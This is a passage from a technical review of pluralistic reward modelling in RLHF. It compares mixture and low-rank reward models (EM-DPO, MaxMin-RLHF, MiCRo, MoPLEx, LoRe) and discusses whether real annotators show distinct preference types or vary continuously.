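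This reply justifies treating patterns across many linked choices as evidence, but not calling every group with similar preferences a value profile. Schwartz defines values as applying across situations. A researcher could test for this by offering people answers that differ in one value but match in length, format and quality, in conversations about work, family and money. If the same people kept choosing the more traditional answer, and had also expressed traditional values in a separate questionnaire, taste would be an unlikely explanation. PRISM includes such a questionnaire, and Community Alignment has more choices per person and more varied answers, but neither dataset has answers matched in this way.

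## Reward models with several user types or continuous user differences

If annotators want different things, a developer can train a mixture reward model, which is a set of $K$ reward models, each meant to represent one type of annotator. Other methods instead give each annotator a position on one or more continuous dimensions. Both approaches beat a single reward model in most published tests, but the results are much weaker for real annotators. Most of the tests use simulated annotators or scoring criteria, so the researchers decided in advance what the differences would be.

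### Training a mixture reward model

The usual training procedure is expectation-maximization, as for mixture models of survey answers. In EM-DPO, the version by Chidambaram and colleagues, the developer picks $K$ and gets a first guess at the groups from a simple clustering algorithm. The expectation step then computes the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to component $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\pi_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}$$

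Here $\pi_k$ is component $k$'s share of annotators, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that component $k$'s model assigns to annotator $i$'s choice in comparison $j$.

Suppose there are two equally common components and an annotator has made three choices. These choices have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 under the first component and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 under the second. The products are 0.224 and 0.072, so the annotator belongs to the first component with probability 0.224/0.296, or 76 percent.

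In the maximization step, the developer retrains every model on all the comparisons, weighted by these probabilities. This annotator's choices count 76 percent towards the first model and 24 percent towards the second. The developer then sets each component's new share to its average probability across annotators. The two steps then repeat, as they did five times in Chidambaram and colleagues' experiments.

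EM-DPO has no separate reward models. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on the comparisons themselves. Each component has its own copy $q_k$ of the original language model $q_0$, and the score of answer $y$ to request $x$ is

$$s_k(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{q_k(y\mid x)}{q_0(y\mid x)}$$

An answer therefore scores highly if training has made the copy more likely to write it. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale.

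Most later papers compare their methods with MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024. It assigns each annotator to exactly one group, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains a single AI system to raise the average score of whichever group is worst off. A minority that the clustering misses gets no protection from this training, so the result depends heavily on how the groups are defined.

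In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated a MaxMin-RLHF experiment on film reviews, in which the majority of simulated annotators liked positive reviews and the minority liked short ones. The minority did badly unless it made up about 20 percent of the annotators, because a separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. SharedRep-RLHF instead lets the groups share some traits, so data from the majority also help train the minority's model.

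### Sorting people or sorting comparisons

MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO sort annotators into groups. MiCRo and MoPLEx sort single comparisons or rankings, so their groups are not profiles of people. In the example above, the annotator belongs to the first component with 76 percent probability. If the three choices were sorted separately, the first two would belong to the first component with 67 and 70 percent probability, but the third would belong to the second component with 60 percent probability.

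Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the components' shares depend on the request as well:

$$P(A\text{ over }B\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,P_k(A\text{ over }B\mid x)$$

One component might then specialise in coding questions and another in stories. This can be useful to a developer, since the same person may want a terse answer to one request and a playful answer to another. But someone who wants both would contribute to both components, and neither would describe their priorities.

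| Method | What it sorts | Test data | K | How the researchers set K | Change in accuracy from a single model, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Annotators | Film reviews, with a planted majority and minority | 2 | Number of planted groups | +2.4 on UltraFeedback and −7.9 on PERSONA, in tests by Li and colleagues |
| EM-DPO | Annotators | Simulated people from four countries; three invented personalities | 4 and 4 | Performance on validation data | +0.3 and +2.4 |
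| MiCRo | Comparisons | HelpSteer2, with five criteria; RPR, with nine | 5 and 10 | Treated as a setting; larger values made little difference | +2.0 and +16.2 |
| MoPLEx | Rankings | UltraFeedback, with four criteria; PERSONA, with 12 profiles | 4 and 12 | Number of planted groups | +9.5 and +18.7 |

The gains are not directly comparable. EM-DPO's gains are averages weighted by group size, and they favour the mixture because Chidambaram and colleagues scored each country with whichever of the four models suited it best. Even so, accuracy on the country data rose only from 73.9 to 74.2 percent. Separate models trained with the true country labels reached 74.8 percent, so there was little to gain from finding the groups. However, EM-DPO increased the margin by which its models scored the chosen answer above the rejected one.

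MiCRo made its large gain on RPR with information that the single model did not have. Its second training stage uses a sentence stating the criterion, for example that an answer should give clear and easy instructions, and 50 labelled examples per criterion. The gap also depends on the training data. When Shen and colleagues trained both models on about 700,000 comparisons and tested them on RPR, the single model scored 80.0 percent and MiCRo 81.1 percent.

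### Groups that the researchers planted

None of these four methods discovered types among real annotators in the tests above. The groups in HelpSteer2, RPR and UltraFeedback are scoring criteria. To train MiCRo, Shen and colleagues turned each criterion's ratings into a separate set of comparisons and then mixed the sets, so the same pair of answers could appear twice with opposite winners, once for clarity and once for humour. A method that separates these comparisons has recovered the scoring criteria.

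The number of components in MiCRo was a poor guide to the number of distinct patterns. On RPR, three of its ten components picked the clearer answer more than 90 percent of the time but the more creative one at most a third of the time. Six others picked the more creative answer 71 to 90 percent of the time and the clearer one at most 38 percent of the time. The tenth was in between. A single dimension from clarity to creativity would describe much of this variation. Shen and colleagues suggest merging components whose predictions are highly correlated.

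The country groups used to test EM-DPO come from real opinion polls, but the annotators are simulated. Each one has a country and answers every question by drawing at random from that country's results. For example, 84 percent of Mexicans in the poll supported using the army to fight drug traffickers, so every simulated Mexican supports it with probability 0.84. A real supporter would probably be more likely than other Mexicans to favour other tough policies too. The simulation removes all such links between answers, so people from the same country differ only by chance, as local independence requires. People in real countries differ by more than chance, as the large differences in values within European countries show.

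The second EM-DPO test simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of components, $K$, by how well the models separated chosen from rejected answers in validation data. This pointed to four components, one more than the number of personalities. Each simulated person made one choice. When that choice was between two options, EM-DPO did no better than a single model (58.0 percent for both). When it was among three, EM-DPO's accuracy rose to 60.4 percent. This fits the proof that three options can reveal differences that two cannot.

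In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group liked answers of 20 to 35 words, another 60 to 90 words, and the third liked technical answers of 40 to 60 words. They described each rater by the average meaning and length of the answers that rater preferred, then clustered these descriptions. They tried two to six clusters and chose three using the silhouette score, which is near 1 when clusters are far apart and near 0 when they touch. The score was only 0.199. The clusters matched the planted groups moderately well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

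Separate reward models for the three clusters raised accuracy to 67.9 percent, from 46.9 percent with a single model. But the single model was easy to beat, because it did worse than chance. The clustering also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers gave it the answers' length, which was one of the main differences they had planted.

In other work, the number of groups, $K$, is openly a practical choice. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups simulated users who label short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. Each group gets its own control program, and someone has to check every program for safety, so the company chooses $K$ based on how many programs it can check. Eight groups would be better than four for a company that can check eight programs, even if its customers vary continuously.

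### What MoPLEx's clustering result shows

Li and colleagues report that MoPLEx improves clustering accuracy by an average of 43.7 percent on UltraFeedback and PERSONA. That figure matches the percentage-point gap on UltraFeedback alone, where MoPLEx put 70.9 percent of rankings in the right group and the best rival put 27.2 percent, barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing. On PERSONA the gap was 37.5 points (57.1 against 19.6 percent). The test sorted single rankings, so EM-DPO, a rival designed to pool several answers from the same person, could not do so.

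UltraFeedback's four groups are helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Li and colleagues kept only requests for which these criteria gave different rankings, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. PERSONA's groups are 12 synthetic profiles that combine age ranges, sexes and races. A language model plays each person.

MoPLEx assigned 57 percent of the PERSONA choices to the correct profile, which is too many to come from the choices alone. Each item is one choice between two answers, so it can identify at most two of the 12 profiles. If the profiles are equally common and any of them could have faced any pair of answers, no method can assign more than 2 in 12 choices correctly, or 17 percent. Either two profiles supplied most of the data, or the wording of the requests and answers revealed the profile, in which case the method partly sorted texts by who they were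 written for.

Li and colleagues also tested MoPLEx's assumption that annotators would rank its machine-written extra answers last. They scored these answers with models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion. More than 81 percent scored below the original answers, and none ranked in the top two. Without the extra answers, accuracy in predicting rankings fell from 75.0 to 70.7 percent, so they seem to help training, possibly because every component has to learn that the original answers beat the same set of worse ones, which keeps the components from settling on odd solutions.

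But the assumption does not help with identification, because it applies to every group in the same way. Li and colleagues could tell that MoPLEx had found the right groups because they had the group labels, which they would not have for real annotators.

### Giving each person a position

Low-rank reward models avoid types. They start from a few basic scoring functions that everyone shares, and give each person their own weights on them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write person $i$'s score for answer $y$ to request $x$ as

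$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y),\qquad w_{ib}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{ib}=1$$

where $R_b$ is one of the $B$ shared functions and $w_{ib}$ is the person's weight on it. "Low-rank" refers to a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer. If the formula holds, $B$ rows are enough to generate all the others.

Suppose one reward function favors brevity and gives a short answer 2 and a long answer 0, while another favors detail and gives the short answer 0 and the long answer 1. Someone who weights the two functions equally scores the short answer 1 and the long one 0.5, and picks the short answer 62 percent of the time. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 scores them 0.4 and 0.8, and picks the short answer 40 percent of the time. Other users can have any weights in between.

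This is the same formula as in archetypal analysis, with scoring functions in place of extreme profiles. A mixture reward model is the special case in which each user's weight is all on one function. The main advantage is that only a few weights have to be estimated for a new user. A reward model may represent each answer by 4,096 numbers. No annotator makes enough comparisons to estimate a personal weight for every number, but one might make enough to estimate eight weights.

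Several other methods also place people on continuous dimensions:

- PAL, by Chen and colleagues (2024), gives each person an ideal point, which is a weighted average of a few prototypes, and compares answers by their distance from it. Someone can be at a prototype or anywhere between them.
- Variational preference learning, by Poddar and colleagues (2024), trains a neural network to turn a person's past comparisons into a short list of numbers. The reward model reads this list along with the answer. The training adds noise to the numbers so that the model also gives sensible scores for people it has not seen.
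- Principal component methods, such as one by Luo and colleagues (2025), find the main directions in which preferences vary and need no further training of a reward model. According to Shen and colleagues, how well this works depends on the model that converts the text into numbers.
- *PEBS* (2026) keeps one reward model and adjusts its scores for each rater. It pulls each adjustment towards the average, in the same way that a good estimate of someone's generosity combines their own choices with those of the population.

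Even in these models, the number of dimensions depends partly on whether weights can be negative. LoRe's can't, so with one shared function everyone has the same ranking of answers. If negative weights are allowed, one function can represent people with opposite tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated users. A model with one function and weights of either sign predicted 89.0 percent of choices, almost the same as LoRe with two functions (88.8 percent), whereas LoRe with one function was at chance. But when weights can have either sign, the shared functions can be recombined in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction, so a researcher can't read them one by one as "the brevity dimension" or "the tradition dimension".

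Tests of continuous models also often use simulated users with built-in differences. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gave each simulated user two randomly chosen traits, such as a preference for long or short answers, which produced 84 distinct users. The method could not use the original PRISM data directly because it needs several people to judge the same answers, and PRISM's participants almost never did.

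### Tests on real annotators

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted preferences better than earlier methods, including for new users. Its published accuracies are unreliable, however, because a bug in the code that prepared the data affected them, as Eldagla and colleagues learned from LoRe's authors. Eldagla and colleagues reran LoRe on corrected data and compared it with their own low-rank model, which splits each person's weights into two parts:

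$$r_i(x,y)=e(x,y)^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_i)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of numbers that represents the answer, and the columns of $V$ are the shared directions. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between person $i$'s weights and $\bar w$. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero leaves a single reward model, so comparing its accuracy with the full model's shows how much the individual differences improve prediction.

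For Community Alignment they used 200 annotators who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English, with a median of 225. They tried 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 dimensions and measured accuracy on conversation turns that the models had not seen:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not trained on these annotators | 64.0% |
| LoRe, 1 dimension | 63.6% |
| LoRe, 5 to 20 dimensions | 60.8% |
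| Shared weights only | 66.9% |
| Shared and personal weights, 5 to 20 dimensions | 67.0% |

Training on these annotators raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain came from the weights they shared. The personal part added 0.07 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Increasing the number of dimensions from 1 to 20 left accuracy flat in Eldagla and colleagues' model, while adding dimensions to LoRe lowered its accuracy. LoRe memorised its training data, predicting 99.5 percent of the comparisons it had trained on but only about 61 percent of new ones.

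The researchers checked several explanations. Removing the penalty that keeps personal weights small made no difference, nor did restricting the test to annotators with at least 200 or 250 comparisons. For 60 annotators left out of training, learning personal weights from five comparisons per annotator lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. With more comparisons the drop shrank towards zero, but personal weights were never more accurate than the shared ones.

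PRISM gave the same result with 1,029 participants. A model fitted to one participant predicted that person's choices no better than a model fitted to another participant picked at random. PRISM has far fewer comparisons per person, so the researchers tested whether the method could find an artificial personal preference that they added to the data. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The data were therefore sufficient to reveal a strong preference of that kind, though the researchers note that the method could have missed weaker preferences or ones that the model represents differently.

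Using a better language model improved predictions more than modeling differences between users did. *PEBS* trained a single reward model for all users on PRISM and tested it on 278 participants it had not seen. The model correctly predicted 64.0 percent of their choices, about 3 percentage points more than the same method with a language model one fourteenth the size.

These results are compatible with Movva and colleagues' finding that annotators in Community Alignment differ significantly in their tastes, because a real difference may rarely change which answer a model should predict. The most divisive feature is whether an answer is written as prose or a list. A single model for everyone would always predict the list, while a model given each person's exact taste would predict prose for the 18 percent who prefer it. Most of them prefer it only slightly, so for two answers that differ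 in nothing else, accuracy would rise by about 2 percentage points. Most pairs differ in other ways too, or don't differ in layout at all, so the overall gain would be much smaller.

Accuracy also misses some differences between annotators. If one annotator would choose an answer 55 percent of the time and another 90 percent, a model that treats them alike gets the same accuracy as one that distinguishes them. Measuring the probability the model gives each choice would be more sensitive.

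### Clustering real annotators

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used real choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model that represents each of 21 workers by a list of numbers, grouped similar workers into two clusters, and gave each cluster its own reward model. A single reward model for all workers predicted 52.1 percent of choices correctly, while the two cluster models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent. All three results are close to the accuracy expected from guessing. The study also did not compare its clusters with random groups of workers, so it does not show how much of the gain could be due to chance.

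The similarities between workers also look unstable. When each worker was represented by a list of eight numbers, the most similar pair reported had a similarity of 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, 21 random lists of eight numbers would contain about one pair that similar. With sixteen numbers per worker, the highest similarity reported was 0.45, between a different pair. If the workers fell into clear types, the length of the list should not change which workers resemble each other.

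The number of clusters does not have to be fixed in advance. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, pool the data of users whose estimated preferences differ by less than a set threshold. A strict threshold leaves little data to pool for each user, which makes the estimates noisy, while a loose one adds more data from users with different preferences. Liu and colleagues prove how the error depends on this trade-off. Choosing the threshold largely replaces choosing $K$, since a stricter threshold generally gives more groups.

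Lack of data may be part of the problem. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (2026) simulated 18 users in three well-separated groups, and an algorithm recovered the groups almost perfectly when each user gave 500 yes-or-no reactions. That is many times what the median person gave in Community Alignment or PRISM. The algorithm assumed little about what people like, and one that assumed more would need less data, but real groups are unlikely to be so neatly separated.

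### Why better prediction does not establish types

Even if a mixture reward model predicted real annotators much better than a single model, the annotators could still vary continuously. For example, people's taste for detailed over brief answers might follow a bell curve on the Bradley-Terry scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most people would be near the middle, and there would be no types. A single model would predict whether someone picks the detailed answer with 50 percent accuracy. A mixture with a "detail" component and a "brevity" component would reach 67.5 percent if it used earlier choices to assign each person to the correct side of the average.

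A continuous model given everyone's exact position also gets 67.5 percent, because the best guess depends only on which side of the middle someone is on. The 17.5-point gain is useful to a developer, but it comes from having information about each person, and the two labels are only one way to store that information.

Shen and colleagues proved that if choices come from several groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data removes. They assumed the groups exist, so the theorem can't be evidence for them. The proof also applies to any prediction made without knowing which group a choice came from. If half of all annotators choose A 90 percent of the time and the other half choose B 90 percent of the time, even a mixture model with the right two components has to predict 50-50 for a new annotator. It can do better only with some of that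 person's choices or other information about them.

A more informative test would fit a mixture and a continuous model to the same annotators, give both models the same past choices from each person, and compare the probabilities they assign to later choices. Even if the mixture predicted better, that might only mean, as with latent class logits, that the continuous model assumed the wrong shape for the distribution of preferences. None of the studies above made this comparison with real annotators.

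Eldagla and colleagues' result leaves open whether a mixture model could find distinct user types. Their model had to estimate several weights for each person. If there were only a few true types, a mixture could pool the choices of everyone in a type and might detect differences too faint to see in one person's choices. But it would be a mistake to look for those types by clustering their model's personal weights. The weights had almost no predictive value in either dataset, so any clusters could easily be patterns in noise.
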